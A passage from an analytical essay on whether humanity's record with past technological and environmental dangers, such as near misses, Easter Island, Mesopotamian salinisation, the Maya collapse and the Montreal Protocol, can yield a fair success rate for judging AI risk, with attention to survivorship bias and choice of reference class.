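One objection is that near misses also show safeguards working. The switch in North Carolina was there to prevent an accidental explosion, and it did. Petrov was at his post so that a person would judge the computer's warning, and he judged it correctly. On this view, a long list of near misses is a reason for confidence, because none of them ended in catastrophe.

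The objection has some force. If the last safeguard worked only half the time, the chance of getting through ten independent near misses would be about one in 1,000, so ten escapes would make that very hard to believe. But the chance would be 35% if the safeguard worked 90% of the time, and 90% if it worked 99% of the time. Ten escapes are therefore less than three times as likely with the better safeguard, even though it fails a tenth as often. The same ten cases would also show that every earlier safeguard had failed ten times. Near misses can therefore justify some confidence in the last safeguard, but they also show that the system relies on it far too often.

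### Civilisations that don't look

Grace Kind (2025), in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, applies the worry about missing observers to spending on prevention. Kind compares two hypothetical civilisations: A spends heavily on finding and deflecting asteroids, while B spends nothing. A occasionally deflects an asteroid and concludes that its strategy works. B concludes the same about its own strategy for as long as no asteroid hits, and if one does, nobody is left to reconsider. Neglect therefore looks more successful to the people practising it than it is. Kind distinguishes this paradox from the anthropic shadow because it concerns how to spend resources, not how to estimate the underlying risk.

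Thomas's argument does not refute all of this. Suppose each century brings a 20% chance of a fatal asteroid. Of 100 civilisations that neglect the danger, about 80 will reach the end of the first century, and all 80 could cite their survival as evidence that neglect works. Someone who polled only the survivors would repeat David's mistake with the centenarians.

B should still take its own survival into account. Suppose B starts out thinking that a risk of 20% a century and a risk of 1% are equally likely. One quiet century should lower its probability for the higher risk from 50% to about 45%, which is too small a drop to justify complacency. Twenty quiet centuries should lower it to between 1% and 2%, and B would then be right to worry less. Kind's claim that neglect makes a danger look smaller is therefore too strong if it means that a long quiet record misleads the people who have it.

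B's real handicap is that it learns slowly. If the risk is 20% a century, A will deflect about two asteroids in its first thousand years and can estimate the danger from them without being hit. B has no telescopes, so it doesn't know about the asteroids that narrowly missed.

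## Which past dangers belong in a fair comparison

Even among the dangers that people survived and recorded, somebody has to decide which ones to compare with AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, which can have very different success rates. AI, for example, is a consumer product, a possible weapon, and a technology that rival companies are racing to build.

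A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, each of which has its own death rate. An insurer could look only at 60-year-old smokers who run marathons, but narrower classes contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only that person. Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, because people still have to decide which similar cases should shape their belief.

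*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them predicted deaths best. Nobody can run that check for AI, which is a single case whose outcome is still unknown.

### Why use a class at all

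*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. The members privately estimated that they would finish a draft in about two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been just as hopeful, realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and nobody ever used the book.

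In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced forecasting errors to a habit of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Someone who forecasts AI's future only from the details of AI risks the same mistake, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic.

Kahneman concedes that the close match in his own case was a fluke, and that the method depends on choosing the right reference class. His question to Fox largely determined that class. He asked about teams that had reached the same stage, which made Fox think of those that later gave up. If Kahneman had asked about teams that had produced a textbook, the success rate would have been 100%.

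Disputes about AI rarely have someone like Fox whom both sides trust. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class of comparable cases. One critic had classed the idea of self-improving AI with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly all failed. The economist Robin Hanson had classed it with sudden accelerations in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. Whichever forecast came true, whoever made it could say afterwards that AI had obviously belonged in that class.

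Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that forecasting from a class requires cases that are close to independent draws from the same source, and that people tend to pick looser analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful without such a strict condition. Yudkowsky's standard would rule out nearly any success rate for technological dangers, while Hanson's would allow a rough one but still let people pick the cases that suit them. The best protection against this is for both sides to agree on the rules for including cases before anyone counts the outcomes.

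### Five rules for including a case

These five rules use features that AI has now and that someone could have looked for in earlier dangers when the warnings came:

| Rule | A case that qualifies | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The danger came from technology | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer | Smallpox, a natural disease |
| Informed people warned of it before anyone knew the outcome | Asbestos | Diclofenac, a painkiller for cattle that poisoned most of India's vultures before anyone suspected it |
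| The possible harm was large | Genetic engineering in the 1970s, which some biologists feared would create deadly germs | MTBE, a petrol additive best known for giving well water a foul taste |
| Strong incentives favoured carrying on | Leaded petrol | Radio messages to aliens, which hardly anyone profits from sending |
| Control needed many actors | Nuclear weapons | A particle collider that a single laboratory could have cancelled |

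The technology rule excludes the eradication of smallpox, one of the optimists' best cases, but smallpox differs from AI in that nobody was making money from it or competing to produce more of it. The rule also excludes the 1918 influenza pandemic and most collapses of pre-industrial societies, though not those caused by farming or irrigation.

Counting only dangers that people warned about probably raises the success rate. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies from the European Environment Agency, acknowledges in its conclusions that nobody could have foreseen some of the costly harms. People can hardly manage a danger they haven't noticed, so leaving out such cases removes mostly failures. The rule still suits AI dangers that people have warned about, but the resulting rate would be too high for any that nobody has thought of.

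Hindsight also affects which warnings people find. The European Environment Agency's account of asbestos begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring people. Historians have looked for early warnings like hers because they know how many people asbestos killed, but few people look for early warnings about materials that proved harmless.

The threshold for large harm involves a trade-off. If only threats of human extinction qualify, the cases resemble what people fear most from AI, but there are very few of them. If the true success rate were 50%, a sample of five independent cases would show a rate of 80% or more about 19% of the time by chance, while a sample of 50 would do so less than once in 80,000 tries. A lower threshold would make the estimate steadier by including more cases, but the estimated rate would be less relevant to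 AI.

The rules about incentives and many actors both describe AI well, but they exclude some of the easier cases, so they probably lower the success rate. An optimist could fairly suspect that a pessimist had chosen them for that reason, and is free to propose other rules that also describe AI. One might be that some of the people building the technology took the warnings seriously, which is true of AI and was true of genetic engineering. That rule might exclude many failures, and it would be as legitimate as the other five because someone could have checked it before knowing how each case ended.

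### Keeping the outcome out of the choice

People can select cases by outcome without meaning to when they name cases after remedies. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is the treaty that phased out CFCs. A list of such treaties will miss any danger for which governments never agreed on a remedy. Listing the dangers themselves, such as ozone depletion and antibiotic resistance, avoids this problem.

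Judging difficulty in hindsight has the same effect. A critic might want to leave out ozone depletion because it was easy to fix. That is fair if the evidence comes from the time of the warning, such as the fact that only a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. But it is unfair if the evidence is that good substitutes turned up later, because finding a solution usually makes a problem look easier than it was.

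Suppose people managed 50 of 100 dangers that all looked equally hard at the start. If a critic drops 25 of those successes because they look easy in hindsight, the success rate falls from 50% to 33%. An optimist can raise it by calling some of the failures impossible and dropping those. The European Environment Agency wanted its case studies to judge governments by "the spirit of the times", and anyone deciding whether a danger was hard should use the same standard.

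### What counts as one case, and when it starts

Nuclear weapons could count as one case or dozens. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some are about the scientists who foresaw the bomb, while others are about arms races, inspections or the safety of power stations. Someone could count the failure to put the bomb under international control in the 1940s as one case and the later treaty against its spread as another, and get a failure and a partial success from the same technology.

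We can also count countries. Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Since nine countries have nuclear weapons today, between 71% and 76% of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. The sample is effectively smaller than it looks, because the programmes were far from independent. Many governments relied on the same American protection and signed the same treaty.

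Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If n cases have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With 35 programmes and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight cases. With a correlation of 0.5, it is just under two. Nobody has measured r for nuclear programmes, but the formula shows how little a long list may add.

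The unit of counting should also match the danger. If one reckless AI project could cause a global catastrophe, a success rate per country is the wrong figure. If ten countries decide independently and each has a 75% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only about 6%. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a similar worry, that repeating the success of nuclear regulation would not be enough if a single powerful AI system could endanger the world. For such a danger, it makes more sense to count the spread of nuclear weapons as one case and record what happened within it.

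The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for each case and for the whole list. Counting from Deane's report, Britain took a hundred years to decide to ban white asbestos, the last common type. The delay is much shorter if counted from when most experts agreed that asbestos caused cancer. Since people are already warning about AI without expert agreement, the first informed warning is the better starting point.

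Starting the list early adds cases but brings in governments that had few inspectors and little science to work with. If the list starts late, too many of its cases are still unresolved. Warnings made between 1945 and 1990 would be a reasonable compromise, though anyone proposing those years should settle on them before looking up how the cases turned out.

### False alarms and technologies nobody built

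Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the next year. People often cite this as a danger that scientists managed well. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the pause, said in 2007 that they had "overestimated the risks", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. If he was right, the danger was largely a false alarm, although he still thought caution had been sensible.

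False alarms belong in the sample because nobody could identify them when the warnings came, and people disagree about whether the warnings about AI are false. But they should be counted separately. Suppose that 40 out of 100 warnings are false alarms, and that people successfully manage 24 of the 60 real dangers. Things turn out fine in 64 cases, but the success rate for real dangers is only 40%. The 64% overstates how well people manage dangers because it includes the false alarms, so someone who thinks AI is truly dangerous should use the 40%.

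Technologies that nobody built are easy to miss for the opposite reason. Maas argues that people remember terrible weapons and failed arms control but largely forget proposals that went nowhere. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Suppose the sample above had also missed 20 real dangers that people avoided by deciding not to build something. Adding them would raise the success rate from 24 out of 60 (40%) to 44 out of 80 (55%).

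Abandoned projects are a serious point in the optimists' favour, but one belongs in the comparison only if someone had a strong incentive to build the technology and fear of the harm helped to stop it. Nuclear-powered aircraft are a doubtful case because cost also counted against them. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to tell why a government gave up on a project.

### Existing lists

Several published lists of past dangers could serve as a starting sample, but their compilers had other purposes, and each list is biased in what it includes.

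The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection is weighted heavily towards failures. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood, from fish stocks to mad cow disease. They say all 14 were "false negatives", meaning that governments and others had treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. They also looked for cases of needless regulation but found none they thought suitable. Such a list can show how long governments took to respond, but almost none of its cases could be examples of timely control. The agency also says that many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had discovered the ozone hole.

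The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), is broader, with a chapter on alleged false alarms and several on unsettled questions such as nanotechnology, but most of its cases are still false negatives. The editors took advice on topics from several groups, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to environmental and occupational health.

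A list made by the research group AI Impacts is skewed in the opposite direction. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), the group looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. It found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around. Because the definition requires restraint, every case on the list is a success at holding back, even if holding back was a mistake.

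The three cases the group investigated were geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. In its summary, the group estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and calls America's strict nuclear safety rules a grave mistake. It also doubts whether the people who held back could have captured much of the benefit, in which case they weren't very tempted. The group wanted to learn when restraint happens, and even that requires studying cases where people gave in to temptation.

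The European agency listed CFCs as a danger that governments noticed too late, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists them among plausible cases of restraint that the group had not yet investigated. Both descriptions are defensible, since governments did act, but only after the damage had begun.

AI Impacts also looked at scientists who considered whether their own work might end the world. This list comes closer to a fair sample because it includes cases based on what scientists feared, regardless of what happened next. Physicists building the atomic bomb wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and biologists worried about genetic engineering. Later scientists argued over a particle collider and over messages to aliens. The fifth and last case is AI.

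The author described the first four as the few relevant examples AI Impacts could find, so fame and chance probably influenced which cases made the list. Readers quickly suggested others, including the quarantine of Apollo astronauts. The list also omits scientists who had the same worry but kept quiet about it. Its biggest weakness for estimating a success rate is that it offers little evidence about managing real dangers. Calculations suggested that the bomb and the collider posed almost no risk of ending the world. The fears about genetic engineering were exaggerated, and the other two questions are still open.

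Hatz's review differs in that it samples studies. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and excluded work that made no recommendations about governing AI or reducing its risks. A scholar who decided that nuclear history has nothing to teach, and so recommended nothing, would not appear, so the review can't show how often the comparison is useful. It doesn't lean clearly towards success or failure, since many of the studies discuss plans that collapsed, but all 43 studies concern a single technology.

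A better starting point is a list of warnings. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects including the pesticide DDT, fluoride in water and nuclear weapons tests. He used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge which had been right. A warning could make the list even if no harm followed, so the list could include false alarms as well as real dangers. Mazur was trying to find early signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. To get a success rate from his list, someone would still have to check whether people acted in time on the true warnings.

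## Whether the collapse of past societies counts

Nearly every danger on those lists comes from the last 150 years. Some of the best-known stories of societies ruining themselves are much older, and optimists about AI rarely mention them. If ancient societies destroyed the land they lived on, they might belong in the comparison as failures, but the evidence for what happened to them is often weaker than popular accounts suggest.

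The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse in 1988 as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", a definition still taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*. Complexity here means features such as cities, officials and specialised trades. By this definition, a society can collapse without many people dying, and a famine that kills half the population isn't a collapse if the government carries on as before. People who cite ancient collapses as warnings, however, usually have mass death in mind.

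### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies in the Pacific about 3,700 km from South America. Polynesians had reached it by about 1250, and their descendants carved hundreds of giant stone statues. European visitors in the 1700s found hardly any trees and perhaps 3,000 people at most.

The geographer Jared Diamond made Easter Island famous as a warning. In *Easter Island's End* (Diamond, 1995), he wrote that the islanders cut down their forest to clear gardens, get fuel, build canoes and move statues, which rival clans kept making bigger. In his account, without large trees they couldn't build canoes to hunt porpoises, the soil eroded, harvests shrank, and war and cannibalism followed. Diamond thought the population had reached 7,000 or even 20,000 before it began to crash around 1700, falling to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size. In his 2005 book *Collapse*, he called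 the island "the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources".

The archaeologist Terry Hunt quoted that line in *Rethinking Easter Island's ecological catastrophe* (2007) and rejected it. He accepted that the forest had gone but blamed much of the loss on rats that came with the first settlers and ate the palm nuts. All the old nut shells he examined in the island's museum had gnaw marks. He also argued that the population had never exceeded 3,000 or 4,000. If he is right, the 3,000 people whom Europeans met were not what remained of a much larger population that had crashed.

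The population did collapse later, and outsiders caused it. Europeans brought diseases and killed some islanders. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and after a smallpox outbreak only about 110 people remained.

Diamond himself mentioned the rats in 1995, so the dispute is over how much they contributed to the loss of the forest. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats* (2025), Hunt and Carl Lipo calculated that the rats could have numbered 11.2 million within 47 years, and that losing 95% of their seeds would have been enough to stop the palms from regenerating. Critics such as Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork think rats did little compared with people. Settlers caused the damage either way, but bringing rats by accident is a very different mistake from knowingly cutting down the last tree.

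The population is the more important question, and it went unsettled for years. Diamond called Hunt and Lipo's conclusions "transparently wrong" in a 2011 reply, quoted in RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. They found two declines before Europeans arrived, in about 1430–1550 and 1640–1700, and linked them to a drying climate and pressure on farmland. Their account also differs somewhat from Diamond's, because they thought deforestation resulted from that pressure and did not itself cause the collapse.

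A few hundred radiocarbon dates make a bumpy curve even when the population is growing smoothly. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* attributes the apparent dips in population to sampling error and to the way laboratories convert radiocarbon ages into calendar years. None of its models produced a collapse before European contact, although there were too few dates to tell which model was right.

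*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) looks at the food supply instead. The researchers used satellite images to map the rock gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes, and found 0.76 km² of them, compared with earlier estimates of 4.9 to 21.1 km². The earlier figures had allowed for more than 16,000 people. Davis and colleagues averaged their own population estimates, added 50% for fish and other crops, and arrived at about 3,000. The same calculation with their highest estimate gives nearly 6,000, and the modern town may cover gardens that satellites can't detect. Hunt and Lipo were also co-authors, so this isn't independent support for their view.

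The ancient DNA is harder to dismiss because it is a different kind of evidence, from a different team. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed crash but were most likely born before the slave raids. A severe crash is detectable in later DNA because everyone born afterwards descends from the few survivors. The team simulated populations with crashes of different sizes and compared their genomes with the real ones. Crashes in the 1600s that left only 10–50% of people alive did not fit, and steady growth with no crash fit best.

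That rules out the collapse Diamond described but not a milder one, so some of the declines Lima and colleagues reported may have happened. DNA also can't show how badly people damaged the island, as Moreno-Mayar and colleagues point out.

A drought may explain some of the cultural changes that Diamond blamed on deforestation. Redmond Stein and his team studied old leaf waxes in Easter Island's wetlands and estimated that annual rainfall fell by 600–800 mm from about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century. The islanders built fewer ceremonial platforms in roughly the same period. Stein said in Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) that the work was "not intended to produce a new parable".

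### How a failure becomes famous

Easter Island became a standard example of failure for reasons that had little to do with how typical it was. In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, Diamond (2005) explained that he wrote about collapses because they raised the most fascinating and important questions he could think of, and he recalled the "romantic mysteries" that attract teenagers to the Maya, Easter Island and Norse Greenland. A society is much more likely to become a romantic mystery if it leaves huge monuments and then appears to vanish. People cleared forests on many Pacific islands, but few of those islands have 80-ton statues to attract similar interest.

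Diamond's choice of cases has the same selection bias as Yann LeCun's list of foolish fears, but it favors pessimism instead of optimism. The printing press on LeCun's list did turn out well, whereas Easter Island's self-inflicted population crash probably never happened, an example of how a story with a useful moral can spread for years before many people check it.

In 2011 Richard Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*, asked in that journal whether humanity would follow the Easter Islanders into extinction, having taken the story from a popular history book. In *The well known story of how Easter Islanders destroyed their island*, Smith (2020) said the story was probably wrong and offered a more optimistic version. That version needs care too, because the islanders still lost their forest and, by Diamond's account, every native species of land bird. Anyone who counts the island as a success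 or a failure has to say which danger they mean, since the islanders failed to save the forest but seem to have avoided a population crash.

### Salt in southern Mesopotamia

Farmers in what is now southern Iraq had irrigated their fields for thousands of years by 2000 BC. River water contains a little salt, which stays behind when the water evaporates. Irrigation also raises the groundwater, which can bring up more salt from below. Where drainage is poor and rain is scarce, the salt builds up around the roots until crops suffer.

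*Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture* (Jacobsen and Adams, 1958) proposed that salt building up in irrigated soil had helped to break up past civilisations. The archaeologist Mark Altaweel summarises the evidence in *Simulating the Effects of Salinization on Irrigation Agriculture in Southern Mesopotamia*. According to ancient records, harvests at Girsu fell from 2,537 litres of grain per hectare in about 2400 BC to 1,460 by about 2100 BC. Harvests at Larsa, in another part of the plain, were about 897 litres per hectare by 1700 BC. Barley, which tolerates salt better than wheat does, rose from 80% of the crop to nearly 98% in about three centuries. Towns in the south shrank after 2000 BC, and political power moved north towards Babylon.

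So the collapse was a long decline in one region, while Mesopotamian civilisation carried on elsewhere. If salt was the reason, people largely caused the decline, because they brought the water. But the link to salt is uncertain. The harvest figures come from different places, nobody knows what a normal harvest was, and invaders from Elam had sacked Ur in about 2000 BC. The historian Marvin Powell attacked the whole theory in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (Powell, 1985). He thought farmers could control salt by resting their fields and flushing them with extra water. Other scholars defended the theory in print three years later.

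Altaweel examined the disagreement with a computer model in which farmers rested their fields for longer when harvests fell. The longer rests limited the salt under some conditions, though salt could still have become a major constraint eventually. The model shows only what farmers could have done. On balance, the salt was real and probably did some harm, but it may not have brought down any particular state.

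### The Classic Maya

Archaeologists are surest about the Maya collapse itself. Between about 750 and 950, royal dynasties fell across the southern lowlands, in what is now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Kings stopped putting up dated monuments, the last known of which is from 909. Most people eventually left or died, though nobody can say with confidence how many did each.

The causes are much less clear. Lake mud and cave deposits show severe droughts, and inscriptions describe frequent wars. Farmers had also cleared much of the forest, which may have made the droughts worse. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, flourished while southern cities emptied, which is hard to explain by drought alone. The Maya therefore caused at most part of the collapse, through farming and war, and only the farming resembles the Easter Island story.

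Several million Maya are alive today. Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010) reviews a book whose contributors prefer to speak of resilience, since populations change but mostly endure. Diamond replied that it made no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" when all or most of its members had died. He has a point about the southern cities, because the survival of Maya people elsewhere doesn't make the emptying of those cities a success.

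### Whether collapse is always a failure

Tainter attributes collapse to the diminishing benefits of complexity rather than to people wrecking their environment. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, bigger armies and longer canals. The first canal may pay for itself many times over, while the fiftieth costs more and waters poorer land. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* sums up his theory of collapse as a response to declining marginal returns on complexity. Eventually, many of a society's members would be better off in a simpler one. Tainter doubted that shortages could explain much by themselves, because complex societies routinely cope with shortages. In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (Tainter, 2006), he found little support for the popular belief that overpopulation or mass consumption had ruined earlier societies.

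Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts more weight on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that societies in which a few people dominate the rest become fragile, and that collapse sometimes left ordinary people better off. After the western Roman Empire fell, for example, people grew taller and healthier. *The People's History of Collapse*, which discusses his book, explains that historians usually see a collapse through records left by the elites, who had the most to lose. Still, Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* reports that Kemp fears our own society is headed for disaster.

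If Kemp is right, some collapses shouldn't count as failures, or at least not for everyone. But the evidence from skeletons has its own survivorship bias. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people badly and 500 of them die. The survivors have twice as much land each, so their children grow taller. Anyone who measured only the later skeletons would conclude that the collapse had been good for people. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), part of a historian's blog series on the fall of Rome, treats economics and population as the decisive evidence, because most Romans left no writing. That evidence has to include population size as well as height.

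### Arguments for and against counting them

The best reason to include collapsed societies is that they are failures, which lists of successes leave out. Missing observers are also less of a problem, because a local collapse leaves neighbours and descendants to study what happened. Easter Island appealed to Jared Diamond partly because it was so isolated that its people, like humanity, had nowhere else to go.

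However, nobody is known to have given an informed warning in any of the three cases. Diamond was guessing when he wrote that any islander who warned about the forest would have been "overridden by vested interests". Mesopotamian farmers probably knew that salt was ruining their fields, but recorded harvests at Girsu fell by an average of less than 0.2% a year, too slowly for any farmer to notice among good and bad seasons. None of these societies had scientific institutions to detect such a trend, or a system of treaties to spread a remedy. People warning about AI have both, though governments may not make good use of them.

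The harm in these cases was local, but that is a weaker objection to counting them than it looks. They can't show how people would respond to a danger to the whole world, but almost no past case can. A danger to one valley should also have been easier to manage, since fewer people had to agree.

A bigger difficulty is that anyone who counts famous collapses must also count societies that faced the same dangers and coped. Egyptians irrigated for thousands of years without ruining their soil, though in large part because the Nile's annual flood washed the salt away. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, people restored forests they had badly depleted, as Diamond himself describes in *Collapse*. In 2004, he and the archaeologist Barry Rolett took a fairer approach, comparing deforestation across many Pacific islands to look for features that made some more vulnerable than others. With that kind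 of sample, researchers can count failures as a share of all cases, which they can't do with three famous ruins.

### The effect on the success rate

Suppose people managed 10 of 20 modern dangers. A researcher could leave out the ancient cases, count them fully, or count each as a quarter of a modern case because it resembles AI less. The table compares the three famous collapses, all scored as failures, with an imaginary fair sample of 50 ancient societies, 35 of which coped.

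| Treatment of ancient cases | Success rate with three famous collapses | Success rate with 50 fairly chosen societies |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 50% | 50% |
| Counted as a quarter each | 48% | 58% |
| Counted fully | 43% | 64% |

All the numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of ancient societies can matter more than the decision to include them. Adding three collapses barely changes the success rate in a list of 20 cases, but it would cut the rate in a list of five from 60% (three out of five) to 38% (three out of eight). A large ancient sample would outweigh the modern cases, and in this example it would support the optimists' argument.

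The ancient cases fail the rule about informed warnings, so they are better left out of an estimate for dangers that people have already warned about. But the slow build-up of salt in irrigated fields resembles AI dangers that nobody has noticed yet more closely than the ozone hole does. A researcher estimating how often people cope with unnoticed dangers would therefore have good reason to give irrigation societies some weight, provided the sample included the ones whose fields stayed fertile.

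## The Montreal Protocol as an unusually easy success

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against CFCs that protects the ozone layer, gives optimists a far better-documented case than any ancient ruin. Critics seldom deny that it succeeded, but many say the success was easy and shows little about how people cope with harder dangers.

### From hypothesis to treaty

CFCs were introduced to make refrigerators safer. Earlier refrigerants were flammable or poisonous, and CFCs were neither. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and, most of all, in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom survives the reaction that destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy thousands more. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

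American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments mostly settled for voluntary codes, and international talks made no progress for years.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Two years later, more than sixty countries met in Montreal. The Americans had proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted a freeze, so they compromised on a 50% cut by 1998. Only 24 countries signed at first, as the chief American negotiator Richard Benedick noted in *Contrasting approaches* (1999), but the treaty took effect within 15 months. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate CFCs entirely by 2000, and later amendments brought that date forward and added other chemicals.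 Every country has now ratified the treaty. At a meeting in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, said that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

### Why countries joined and complied

The economist Scott Barrett explains the treaty's design in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They must limit both their production and their consumption (production plus imports minus exports), so a country can't meet its target by closing its factories and buying from abroad.

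Poorer countries got easier terms. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. Since 1990, rich countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers poorer members' extra costs of doing without the chemicals. The agreed budget for 2027–2029 is $695 million, nearly half of it unspent from earlier years.

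Members also review the science and technology at least every four years. They can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without asking every parliament to ratify the treaty again. Barrett thinks these reviews encouraged invention, because a company that developed a substitute could expect members to phase out the chemical it replaced.

The trade ban and the fund work together. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country c and that the fund would pay it f. Let t be the trade it would lose if every other country were a member, and m the share of the world market already inside the treaty. Joining pays if

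f + tm > c

Suppose joining costs a country c = 10, the fund pays f = 6 of that, and losing all its trade would cost it t = 10. If members make up m = 20% of the market, joining is worth 6 + 2 = 8, so the country stays out. If they make up two-thirds, joining is worth about 12.7, so the country joins, which raises m for everyone still outside. m was large from the start because the treaty could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. Where the fund covers the whole cost, f equals c, and any loss of trade is enough to make joining worthwhile.

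India, for example, had been planning to expand its CFC industry, but it joined in 1992 once its export market was shrinking and members had promised to help with the costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett says the threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

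### The case that it was easy

Sunstein asks why the US pushed so hard for this treaty and later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. His answer is mostly about American costs and benefits. He reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
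| US carries out the treaty's cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Other countries join too | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million extra Americans by 2165 if nobody acted. Sunstein concedes that the figures are open to question, and the EPA had an interest in making the treaty look good. But even if the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, the US would still have gained more than six dollars for each dollar it spent by acting alone. Influential estimates for Kyoto, by contrast, suggested that the US would lose money even if every country complied.

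The companies' interests also favored a limit on CFCs. A few firms made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, had already lost much of its American aerosol business. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that American firms were well placed to sell. By 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze.

Some of the most powerful firms expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol, which may explain its politics better than the national totals do. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that such totals are of limited use for predicting what a government will do. A policy can benefit a country enormously and still fail because a few powerful firms would lose by it.

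Still, the EPA's figures show that America could not have solved the problem alone, even though acting alone was worthwhile for it. Projected ozone loss by 2100 was 50% without controls, 49% with American cuts alone, and 1.2% with the treaty. The return was also lower for the world as a whole. Sunstein's rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, puts benefits to 2060 at $1,131 billion and costs at $235 billion. That is about five dollars for each dollar spent, which is excellent but far below America's 170.

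### Whether it only looks easy in hindsight

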